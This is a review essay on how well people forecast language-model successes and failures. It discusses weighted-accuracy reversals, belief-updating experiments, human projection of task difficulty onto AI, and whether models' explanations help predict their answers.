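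Vafa and colleagues prove a general version of this reversal. On a fixed set of questions, a model's performance is Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)), where p(x) is the share of questions of type x and t is 1 if the model's answer f(x) is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model that gets right everything another model does can never have the lower total. When people choose the questions, p(x) becomes h(x | f), which depends on the model they are choosing for. The stronger model can then score lower, unless it is always right or the weaker one is always wrong. They prove this with a hypothetical user who gives the stronger model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so the stronger model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1.

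No real user chooses questions that badly. The proof shows that a benchmark score can't rule out a reversal, but not how often reversals happen, which depends on the beliefs people form.

### Scores for eight models

The paper compares beliefs with results using a measure called weighted accuracy:

ℓ_α(y, b) = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly. The score is b when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong, so α sets how much failures count compared with successes. The paper averages this score over question pairs and divides by the highest possible total, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

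Each α corresponds to a rule for when to use the model. Suppose an error does α times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Delegating a question then does at least as much good as harm on average if b ≥ α(1 − b), or equivalently b ≥ α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% for α = 1, 90% for α = 9, 95% for α = 19, and 99% for α = 99.

Vafa and colleagues drew 500 random question pairs and gave the questions to eight models, all from around 2023. They used BERT's predictions as a stand-in for people's beliefs instead of asking people for new forecasts.

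| Model | 99% threshold | 95% threshold | 90% threshold | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.379 | 0.386 | 0.408 | 0.569 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.382 | 0.386 | 0.397 | 0.528 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.384 | 0.387 | 0.393 | 0.517 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.381 | 0.384 | 0.393 | 0.512 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 0.386 | 0.388 | 0.395 | 0.499 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7B) | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.393 | 0.495 |
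| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.388 | 0.390 | 0.396 | 0.494 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.392 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.466 |

At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 has the best score and Alpaca, a much smaller model, has the worst. At 99%, they swap places. The paper concludes that larger models can induce false confidence, so that people who need to avoid mistakes would rely on them too much. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024), a news article about the study, makes the stronger claim that simpler models outperformed very large ones such as GPT-4 when people put more weight on incorrect responses.

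The table supports a narrower claim, that Alpaca overtakes GPT-4 only at the 95% threshold. At 90%, where failures already count nine times as much as successes, GPT-4 still has the highest score.

### How far to trust the reversal

GPT-4 trails Alpaca by 0.013 at the 99% threshold, but the table gives no standard errors. If we guess that a model failed on 200 of the 500 questions, and that beliefs on those questions had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error would be about 0.15/√200 ≈ 0.011. Asking every model the same questions removes some of the noise from the comparison, but a gap of 0.013 could still plausibly be chance, and the paper doesn't report enough to rule that out.

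A larger sample wouldn't fix the measure itself. At high thresholds, almost all the weight falls on the questions a model gets wrong, so the score mostly records how much people doubted the model on those questions. Take a model that is right 90% of the time and that people always believe with probability 0.8. With α = 99, its score is

(0.9 × 0.8 + 99 × 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 99 × 0.1) = 2.70 / 10.8 = 0.25.

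A model that is right half the time, and that people always believe with probability 0.5, gets

(0.5 × 0.5 + 99 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 99 × 0.5) = 25 / 50 = 0.50.

The second model scores twice as high, even though it is far less accurate and people know no more about which of its answers will be wrong. If people act on the first model's answers with probability 0.8, they act on a wrong answer in 8% of cases, compared with 25% for the second model. Dividing by the highest possible total removes this difference from the score.

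Weighted accuracy is not a proper scoring rule, because better forecasts can lower the score. If people correctly raised their belief in the first model from 0.8 to 0.9, its score would fall from 0.25 to 0.17. If they decided it was always wrong, its score would rise to 0.92.

One defence of the measure is that someone choosing a model for medical advice may care most about whether they will doubt it when it is wrong, and the 99% column comes close to measuring that. On this reading, Alpaca's score of 0.392 means that the average belief on its failed questions was about 0.61, compared with about 0.62 or 0.63 for GPT-4. The simulated participants were therefore slightly more confident on questions that GPT-4 got wrong than on questions that Alpaca got wrong, which is a much weaker claim than saying Alpaca is the safer choice.

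People with a 99% threshold also might not have delegated those questions, since someone who is only 62% confident wouldn't use either model. The formula gives partial credit for every degree of belief, as if people delegated a question with probability b, so it records a difference even where the actual decision might be the same.

An appendix to the paper addresses part of the problem by repeating the comparison with weighted cross-entropy, which is the log score with failures weighted by α. GPT-4 is again best at the 50% threshold (0.588) and worst at 99% (0.977, against 0.938 for Alpaca). It is still the best of the eight models at 95%, so the reversal starts at a higher threshold than under weighted accuracy.

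This shows that the reversal doesn't depend on scoring beliefs linearly. But the cross-entropy weights failures just as heavily, so it still rewards doubt. At α = 99, the best-scoring constant forecast for a model that is right 90% of the time is about 0.08. Cross-entropies of 0.938 and 0.977 correspond to beliefs of about 0.61 and 0.62 on failed questions, so both measures reflect the same small difference in the same data.

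The unweighted scores in the appendix may be more informative. For five of the eight models, including all three sizes of Llama-2, the simulated beliefs had a worse cross-entropy than the 0.693 that results from always forecasting 0.5. Even GPT-4's good result at the 50% threshold may have little to do with people's insight. If someone gave every question a probability of 0.62, their weighted accuracy at that threshold would be about 0.57 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.48 for one that is right 40% of the time. The observed scores range from 0.466 to 0.569. Much of the apparent alignment could therefore come from optimistic forecasts fitting accurate models better.

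### The stand-in for people

The way BERT's predictions were converted into beliefs is another reason to be cautious about the scores. Where BERT predicted no belief change, the simulated person kept their first estimate. Otherwise, the procedure adjusted the belief using the predicted chance of a change and the average beliefs people had stated after correct or incorrect answers. People don't change their estimates for most random pairs. The scores therefore depend heavily on what people expected before seeing any answer, which makes them an odd way to judge how well people generalize from one answer.

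The simulated beliefs also depend on the model only through whether it got the first question right. A more accurate model gets more first questions right, and correct answers tend to raise confidence, so confidence will tend to be higher even on the questions the model fails. This alone could put GPT-4 last at the 99% threshold, even if it is no more erratic than Alpaca.

Real users also choose their questions rather than drawing them at random from an exam. Someone who has seen a model handle economics will probably try it on more economics. Their inference from the first answer may be much better or much worse there than across random subjects. The paper's theory is about people choosing questions, but its scores for the eight models don't account for that choice.

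The individual failures in the survey are more persuasive than the ranking. In one pair, Llama-2 (70B) correctly tracked which positions football players held after a series of swaps. Participants who saw this became more confident that the model would solve another puzzle with the same players and almost the same wording, but it failed. In another pair, the model worked out a household's propensity to consume and then got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. These cases were picked as examples, so they don't show how common such failures are, but people's actual forecasts went wrong in the way the theory describes.

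The scores are out of date because developers have replaced all eight models, and nobody appears to have rerun the comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Reusing the same questions would also be a problem. If a newer model got 95% of 500 questions right, its 25 failures would carry 84% of the weight at the 99% threshold. A useful rerun would need harder questions, new forecasts from people and a score that doesn't reward distrusting the model on every question.

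### Forecasting people instead

In a small side experiment in the paper, the researchers tested whether people forecast each other any better than they forecast language models. It used only high-school chemistry questions and short logic puzzles. Participants knew that the answers they saw came from either a person or an AI, but not which. The researchers collected 300 answers from 15 people and used 585 question pairs to compare participants' beliefs with how often people and language models got the questions right.

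Human answerers were correct more often when participants were more confident about them. The relationship between confidence and accuracy was less clear for language models. A strength of the design is that participants couldn't apply different assumptions to people and to AI. The same way of generalizing worked better on people than on language models. But two kinds of question and 15 answerers provide very little evidence, and Vafa and colleagues call for a broader study.

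Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers, told MIT that the inference fails because language models don't show the patterns of expertise that people do. He gave another possible reason, that people have had far less practice with language models than with each other and may improve. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured each participant only once.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a few well-chosen questions can show that a person understands a concept because people tend to misunderstand it in familiar ways, which those questions catch. A model that misunderstands the concept in some other way can answer all of them correctly. The paper finds high rates of this failure even in models that do well on ordinary benchmarks. If so, people who design exams could make the same mistake as careless users who read too much into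 one answer.

### More than one answer

In practice, people see many answers from a model before deciding how far to rely on it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) followed 240 people through 30 rounds each, with ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI do it, saw whether the AI was right, and then estimated its chance of being right next time. The AI was a script that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, so the study measures how people learn from a record of successes and failures, not how predictable any real model is.

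The researchers compared each change of belief with what Bayes' rule would require. The comparison treats a person's starting belief p₀ as if it came from S earlier observations. After c correct answers and w wrong ones, the belief should be

(S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + w).

Someone who starts at 0.7 with S = 10 should drop to 7/11, or about 0.64, after one wrong answer. The researchers estimated S by asking people in advance what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one, so the benchmark depends largely on each person's own account of how they would react. In the strictest version of the analysis, people moved in the right direction but only 52% as far as they should have, so the person in this example would drop to about 0.67.

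Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. People who ended one task 10 points more confident than others started the next about 3 points more confident, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because participants knew they were using the same AI, and a system that is poor at one task may well be poor at others. The experiment fixed the three accuracy levels independently, but participants had no way to know that. How much carry-over would be reasonable depends on how strongly real models' abilities correlate across tasks.

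One result supports the basic assumption of the one-answer study. People delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in their own ability, and their beliefs about the AI had the stronger influence. A wrong forecast is therefore likely to change what people delegate.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs didn't change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved on average about 95% as far as the benchmark required. The earlier figure of about half, which suggested slow, steady learning, therefore seems to have combined many beliefs that didn't change with a smaller number that changed almost as much as the benchmark required. The 95% figure doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly, because it leaves out the cases where their beliefs stayed the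 same. As in the one-answer survey, wrong answers were somewhat more likely than correct ones to prompt a change, even after allowing for how surprising each answer was.

A participant whose estimate drops from 70% to 68% may leave the slider where it is, so their belief can change without their report changing. Biswas and colleagues stress that their data can't distinguish such unreported changes from a real failure to learn. The same doubt applies to the finding that most question pairs change nobody's belief. Participants in the one-answer survey received a flat payment and had little reason to report small changes. Still, there is some sign that the lack of movement matters, because people who never changed a report were off by about 30 points on average at both the start and the end of a task, while the others improved from about 31 points to 21.

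Risking money gives people a reason to take small differences seriously. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. They paid a randomly drawn price only if it was no higher than their bid, so it made sense to bid what the chance was worth to them.

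Participants bid an average of $0.27 after seeing one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If they cared only about the expected payment, those bids imply success chances of 54%, 48% and 42%, compared with the 90%, 70% and 50% success rates they had just seen. A 40-point fall in the tool's observed success rate lowered the implied forecast by only 12 points. Dislike of risk may explain part of the gap, and so may participants' doubts about their own skill, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves. Bids are useful for measuring reliance, but asking people for a probability is a much better way to measure their forecasts.

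Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference small enough to be chance. In the one-answer survey, by contrast, failing an easy question seemed especially damaging. The two results may be compatible, because people who see ten attempts in order of difficulty can fairly easily spot the pattern of failures. Someone who notices that the tool fails only on simple diagrams can bid less for those and more for the complex ones, which would leave their average bid about the same.

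## What people assume about AI errors, and whether feedback corrects it

A person who fails an easy question probably isn't much good at the subject. Participants in the one-answer survey seemed to judge language models the same way. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) expresses this habit as a rule that can predict people's forecasts. The rule combines human projection with a simple theory of ability, and the paper tests it with maths problems, repeated delegation and a parenting chatbot.

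### One scale of ability

The theory, which Dreyfuss and Raux call the ability model, puts everyone who attempts a subject on a single scale. A solver has ability θ, a question has difficulty δ, and p(θ, δ) is the chance of a correct answer, which rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that success on a hard question is a stronger sign of high ability than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy question is a stronger sign of low ability than failure on a hard one. Standardised tests use formulas with these properties to estimate students' ability.

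Suppose a strong solver gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak solver gets 90% and 20%. You think a new solver is equally likely to be either. A strong solver is three times as likely to answer a hard question correctly, so seeing one correct hard answer raises the chance that the solver is strong from 50% to 75%. A weak solver is ten times as likely to fail an easy question, so seeing one easy failure instead lowers that chance from 50% to 9%.

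| What you see | Chance the solver is strong | Forecast for another hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Success on an easy question | 52% | 41% |
| Success on a hard question | 75% | 50% |
| Failure on a hard question | 33% | 33% |
| Failure on an easy question | 9% | 24% |

The paper's formal version has the inequality for failures backwards. As printed, it implies that failing a hard task is a worse sign than failing an easy one, which contradicts the paper's own predictions and the standard test formulas.

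Projection enters through the difficulty that people imagine a question has for an AI:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

λ is 1 when people judge a task's difficulty for the AI entirely by its difficulty for humans, and 0 when they know how hard it is for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula by modelling a person who starts with human difficulty as a guess and adjusts it using what they know about the AI. The less reliable that knowledge is, the closer λ gets to 1. Projection can therefore be a sensible fallback, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't call it a mistake in itself.

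People who project human difficulty onto an AI misjudge it when its errors don't follow that pattern. If an AI gets 80% of questions right at every level of human difficulty, failing an easy question is no worse a sign than failing a hard one. People who project will still react more strongly to the easy failure. They will also expect too much of the AI on easy questions and too little on hard ones.

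### Forecasting a person and forecasting ChatGPT

The maths experiment used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test. The researchers gave the problems to adults online and measured each problem's difficulty for humans as the percentage who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 tried each problem once and got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person.

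Participants solved each problem themselves, then gave the percentage chance that another solver had got it right. For one group of 222 people, the other solver was a randomly chosen human, and for another group of 911, it was ChatGPT. Neither group heard about the other.

For each extra point of human difficulty, forecasts of success fell by 0.65 percentage points for a human and 0.32 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly depended on human difficulty. The paper reports a slope of −0.001 (standard error 0.001), but this appears to score each answer as 0 or 1. On the percentage scale used for the forecasts, the slope is about −0.1 (standard error about 0.1). This is compatible with zero, but the gap between the forecast and actual slopes is slightly smaller than the reported figures suggest.

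People estimated ChatGPT's overall success rate well, with an average forecast of 80%, but they overestimated how much it depended on difficulty. Their forecasts fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT solved roughly 80% at every level of difficulty. Forecasting 65% when the true rate is 80% adds only about 0.02 to a Brier score. But someone who delegates whenever their forecast is above 75% would hand over the easy problems and keep the hard ones, even though ChatGPT was about equally good at both.

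The slope for ChatGPT may be gentler partly because people expected it to be better at maths. Anyone whose forecasts are nearly all close to 100% will have a gentle slope, and the people who were most optimistic about human solvers had a slope of −0.35, close to the one for ChatGPT. This comparison therefore can't settle how strongly people projected, or show that they projected only halfway.

The researchers also tested how people learn from one answer by having them make forecasts before and after seeing it, as in the one-answer survey. The forecasts were always about a hard problem. According to the fitted slopes, a correct answer from ChatGPT to one of the hardest problems raised forecasts by about 13 points more than a correct answer to one of the easiest. A wrong answer to one of the hardest problems lowered forecasts by about 5 points less than a wrong answer to one of the easiest.

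The larger effect, for successes, could also come from similarity. People were forecasting a hard problem, so they may have given more weight to success on another hard problem without thinking about ability. For failures, similarity should have the opposite effect, because it would make the hard failure more relevant. The 5-point effect for failures is smaller, but it is better evidence for the ability model.

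Forecasts for both easy and hard problems would have helped separate these explanations. But according to the experiment's registered plan, *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023), forecasts of ChatGPT on easy problems already averaged above 90%, which left little room for a success to raise them. Problems of medium difficulty would avoid that ceiling.

### Sixty rounds of feedback

Experience might not correct these assumptions, because the ability model cannot represent an AI that beats people on hard problems and loses to them on easy ones. A user who sees the AI beat people on the hard problems concludes that it has more ability, and so expects it to beat them on the easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a user who projects fully, and already knows how able people are, ends up using the AI for both kinds of problem or for neither.

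A user who uses the AI for neither task can continue that way indefinitely, because they never see any of its results. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI with uneven abilities, makes the related point that cautious users may never discover a new model's improvements because they never try the tasks on which it has improved.

In the delegation experiment, participants saw 30 easy and 30 hard maths problems in random order. They chose either a person or an AI to solve each problem, then learned whether the answer was correct. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants decided who should handle ten more problems of each kind. Giving the AI only the hard problems would produce 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 13.2 for giving it all of them and 10.1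 for giving it none.

The researchers presented the AI to some participants as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. They presented it to others as a "black box", which the instructions described without human references. At the end, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group chose.

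Projection may not explain all of the 34%. Someone who divided the easy problems evenly would see 15 results from people and 15 from the AI, and the AI would look at least as good about 30% of the time by chance. Some participants may therefore have drawn a reasonable conclusion from an unlucky sample. Chance is less likely to explain the difference between the two groups, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

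These figures come from a second sample of only 117 people. In the first sample, of 309 people, fewer also used the black box for everything, but no more of them made the best choice. Many had misjudged which problems people find hard, so the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The evidence that the black box reduces overuse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves decisions.

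The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which could have reduced overuse without changing how they generalized. Adjusting for those expectations left the difference at about 20 points. By the end, participants who saw the black box also no longer tended to give the AI high forecasts on hard problems just because they had done so on easy ones, which is consistent with their having stopped judging it on a single scale.

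Other studies suggest that people learn an AI's overall accuracy more easily than its particular strengths. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who were told the right answers adjusted how much they relied on a language model's advice within a few rounds. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence against this.

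Outside experiments, feedback is often late or missing. As *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out, people usually ask language models about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing errors. Someone who takes career advice may wait years to find out whether it was good.

An experimenter who tells forecasters how accurate a model is can't assume that they will use the information well. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave some participants information about the accuracy of an AI that recommended either "over 21" or "under 21". Their later estimates of its accuracy were off by 14.4 points for "over" recommendations and 21.6 for "under", compared with 20.5 and 26.6 for people without the information. But the information made little difference to how they revised their beliefs after a recommendation.

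### Strange mistakes

People also judge an AI by how human its mistakes look. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot that matches each question to an answer people have already checked. When Dewey goes wrong, it usually gives sound advice on something the user didn't ask about.

Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Answers about where to install the seat and about brands of baby food would be equally useless, but the second would be much stranger, because a person might have misunderstood the question the first way. The researchers found pairs of real conversations like this, in which users asked the same thing in different words. Other parents rated the two answers as equally useless but found one misunderstanding much more reasonable.

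In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. For half of them the useless answers were the reasonable mistakes, and for the other half the unreasonable ones. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. After reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% after unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used it. The effect on choices is fairly convincing, but the effect on use is based on very few people.

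Participants also forecast how often Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly, and unreasonable mistakes lowered this forecast by 80% more than reasonable ones did. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that this reaction is misplaced, because Dewey is usually accurate despite its unreasonable mistakes. However, lowering the forecast would be justified if systems that make such mistakes are less accurate in general, which the experiment didn't test. Unreasonable mistakes are also less likely to mislead users, since someone choosing a car seat is unlikely to follow advice about baby food.

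### Do models find the same questions hard?

Projection misleads people less when a model's errors closely follow how difficult humans find the questions. In the largest early study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that models failed more often on questions humans find harder, but still could not be relied on for easy ones. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting data, and rated difficulty by how often people expected an average person to fail.

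Accuracy fell clearly as difficulty for humans rose, except for BLOOM on addition. This is consistent with the flat pattern for ChatGPT on school maths, because the additions alone ranged from one to 100 digits. Over a range that wide, even a rough link between human and model difficulty is easy to see.

The models still made mistakes on very easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. Post-trained models also gave many more wrong answers where the base models had avoided answering or written something irrelevant. A user who had learned to treat a sensible-looking reply as a sign of competence would have been worse off with these models.

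Checking the answers didn't make up for this. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to judge the models' outputs often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could see were difficult. Relying on their checks was reasonably safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, probably because those answers are simple to verify. In a later document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar problems in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe these examples as anecdotal, so the collection doesn't show how common the problems were.

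The most detailed recent evidence comes from *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026), which compared models with real candidates on 339 maths questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, using error rates from hundreds of thousands of people. The slope is the number of points a model's error rate rises for each one-point rise in the human error rate, so a slope of 0 means there is no link. With reasoning turned off, so that the models answered immediately, the slope was 0.74 for GPT-5.1 and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.5. With reasoning on, it fell to 0.14 and 0.32 respectively. For Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning on, it was 0.01.

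These slopes are best treated as rough. The line for GPT-5.1 with reasoning has an intercept of −9.4, so it gives an error rate of only 4.6% on a question that every candidate failed. But the paper reports an average error of 6.8% for the model, and a line fitted to those results couldn't lie entirely below their average.

A slope near 0 can also mean that a model makes almost no mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% of the questions right, which leaves about two errors, too few to show much of a pattern. Someone who projects will still needlessly doubt such a model on hard questions.

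Questions that were harder for people still tended to be harder for models, across all those that Park and colleagues tested. With reasoning on, the models averaged 83% on questions that at most half of candidates failed and 59% on those that more than three-quarters failed. But reasoning sometimes made models do worse on easier questions. With reasoning off, GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered a question that 38% of candidates had failed, but when reasoning was turned on, it wrote thousands of tokens and got the question wrong in all five runs. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether reasoning is on, because it changes which questions a model fails as well as how many.

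Results from other tasks are mixed:

- On Dutch word puzzles, *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on items that people found easier. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had got wrong.
- On everyday reasoning, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found a correlation of 0.89 between people's accuracy and that of gemma-4-12b across categories of question. This was the best match among the models tested, and averaging by category hides differences between individual questions.
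- On complex sentences, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that the gap between human and model accuracy was about twice as large for some structures as for others.
- On grading short answers, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed with each other and how well models agreed with them.

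Model errors are not, in general, becoming more closely tied to what people find hard. Expecting a model to do worse on tasks that are harder for people can therefore be accurate for one model and misleading for another. If people still lowered their forecasts by 0.32 points per point of human difficulty, their forecasts would match the reported slope for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning but would be more than twice as steep as the slope for GPT-5.1. This comparison is only an illustration, because the two studies used different tests and different groups of people. But since the link between human difficulty and errors can vary between models, experimenters have to measure it for each model they study.

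### Choices in the design of an experiment

To measure that link, an experimenter needs human results on the same questions. A language model's estimates of how hard people find them are a poor substitute. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models didn't reliably make better estimates, and that models' estimates tended to match each other more closely than they matched real students' results. The experimenter should also check apparent failures on easy questions by hand. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reviewed widely used tests and found that, on most of them, most apparent errors came from bad questions or wrong answer keys, though almost every model still made some real mistakes.

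To give forecasters a reason to report what they believe, Dreyfuss and Raux used a binarized scoring rule, in which a forecast determines the chance of winning a fixed prize. In the rule's usual form, that chance is 1 minus the Brier score, or 1 − (q − y)², where q is the forecast and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A forecast of 0.8 therefore wins with a probability of 96% if the answer is yes and 36% if it is no. Paying people directly according to their Brier score would encourage those who dislike risk to move their forecasts toward 0.5. With a single fixed prize, an honest forecast gives them the best chance of winning. Dreyfuss and Raux explained the rule in simple terms and put the details behind a button, because earlier work had found that people may try to game the rule.

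Researchers can separate what people assumed from what they learned by asking for a forecast both before and after showing them an answer. The questions should vary in difficulty, so that the result isn't caused by ceiling effects or by similarity between the questions. Having participants solve each problem first, as in the maths experiment, shows them how hard it is, but may also encourage them to assume it is as hard for the AI. An experimenter could test this by having only half of the participants solve the problems first.

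An experimenter studying people's initial assumptions should withhold results until all the forecasts are in. To study learning, it is better to show what the model did on every question, including those a participant wouldn't have delegated. Otherwise, people who distrust the model will see less evidence about it, and their forecasts may stay poor for that reason alone. Biswas and colleagues also found that people were more likely to revise a forecast when the outcome was further from it, so small errors may take many rounds to correct.

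When an experiment compares two models, both should have the same neutral name and appear in the same format. If one is presented as Morgan and the other as a black box, people may generalize differently about them even if the models make the same errors.

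## Forecasting a model's answers with and without help

Most of the studies so far asked people whether a model would get a question right. Forecasters can also try to predict the model's answer, even if they don't know the correct one. If a model has just answered that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a forecaster would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. That forecast may be right even though penguins can't fly.

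Researchers call this task counterfactual simulatability. Simulatability is how accurately someone can predict a model's output on a new input, given some information about the model. "Counterfactual" means the new input is a variation on one the model has already answered. The forecaster sees the original question and the model's answer, sometimes with the model's explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to the related question.

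The eagle example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method for explanations in ordinary prose. In one of the paper's real cases, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly isn't hard to find.

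On yes/no questions, the answers people inferred from an explanation matched the model's actual answers about 80% of the time. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how well it predicted the model's answers, even though raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.39 with each other.

The 80% doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because Chen and colleagues had no condition without them. They also left out related questions that the explanation didn't settle. Later studies ask for two forecasts, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes as

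ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′) and ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′).

Here P is the forecaster, x is the original question, y is the model's answer to it, e is the explanation and x′ is the new question. The value of the explanation is the accuracy of ŷ₂ minus the accuracy of ŷ₁.

### Twenty-eight people forecasting GPT-4

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran both versions with people. They took yes/no questions from StrategyQA, a collection in which each question depends on several unstated facts, and produced follow-up questions in seven ways. In three of these, a language model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 3.3) wrote a follow-up whose answer it thought it could confidently guess from the first answer. The other four changed the original question in a particular way:

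- **Presupposition flip:** GPT-4 added an "if" clause meant to reverse the answer. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up was whether they could if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of pins.
- **Contextualization:** the researchers added one or two relevant facts.
- **Lexical substitution:** they replaced a key term with a synonym or a broader term.
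- **Scalar adjustment:** they replaced a word such as "all" with a stronger or weaker one, such as "some".

The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. The instructions called GPT-4 "the robot" and told participants to forecast its answer, not give their own. For each follow-up question, they guessed whether GPT-4 would answer yes or no, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a short reason. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, either reasoning written before the answer or a justification written after it.

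The table gives accuracy on 100 questions of each type. The second column shows how often a forecaster who always repeated the model's first answer would be right. It comes from the full question sets, not just the questions participants saw, so it is only a rough baseline.

| Type of follow-up | Repeating the first answer | People without explanation | People with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
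| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 48% | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 48% | 58% | 58% |
| Presupposition flip | 47% | 36% | 40% |
| Contextualization | 65% | 76% | 82% |
| Lexical substitution | 60% | 76% | 80% |
| Scalar adjustment | 60% | 82% | 84% |
| All | 54% | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The type of question affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. People predicted well when the follow-up was a light edit of the original question. They did little better than chance on questions written by language models, although the models had supposedly chosen questions with guessable answers.

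On presupposition flips, people did worse than chance, and without explanations they were right only 36% of the time. This is possibly because they expected the new condition to change GPT-4's answer more often than it did. The instructions may have encouraged this by listing "opposite conditions, opposite answer" among the typical ways to reason.

Explanations raised overall accuracy by two percentage points, or about 14 forecasts in 700. The published table doesn't show how many forecasts switched between right and wrong, which we would need to know to judge whether the gain could be chance. If 100 switched, with 57 becoming right and 43 becoming wrong, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The 700 forecasts also aren't independent, because they came from only 28 people and 50 original questions. The results make a gain of 15 points on questions like these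 unlikely, but they can't distinguish a gain of two points from none or show which types of question benefit most.

Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The explanations seem to have made people feel they understood GPT-4 without making them much better at predicting it. Part of either rise could also have come from seeing the questions a second time, because everyone forecast without explanations first. A control group that forecast twice without explanations would have shown how much.

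The participants' written reasons suggest when an explanation helps. Some participants found a rule in the explanation that also answered the follow-up question, such as the fact that lunch programmes cover only eligible students. Others were right at first, then changed their minds because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve people's forecasts, but their results are too weak to establish that.

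### Explanations read by language models

The best evidence that explanations help comes from an experiment in which the forecasters were language models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models for yes/no judgments about people based on short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and also gave them moral dilemmas. Five models, four of them among the 18, then forecast each model's answer to a similar case, usually one that differed in at most two features. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, seeing the model's explanation of its first answer raised forecasting accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model being forecast.

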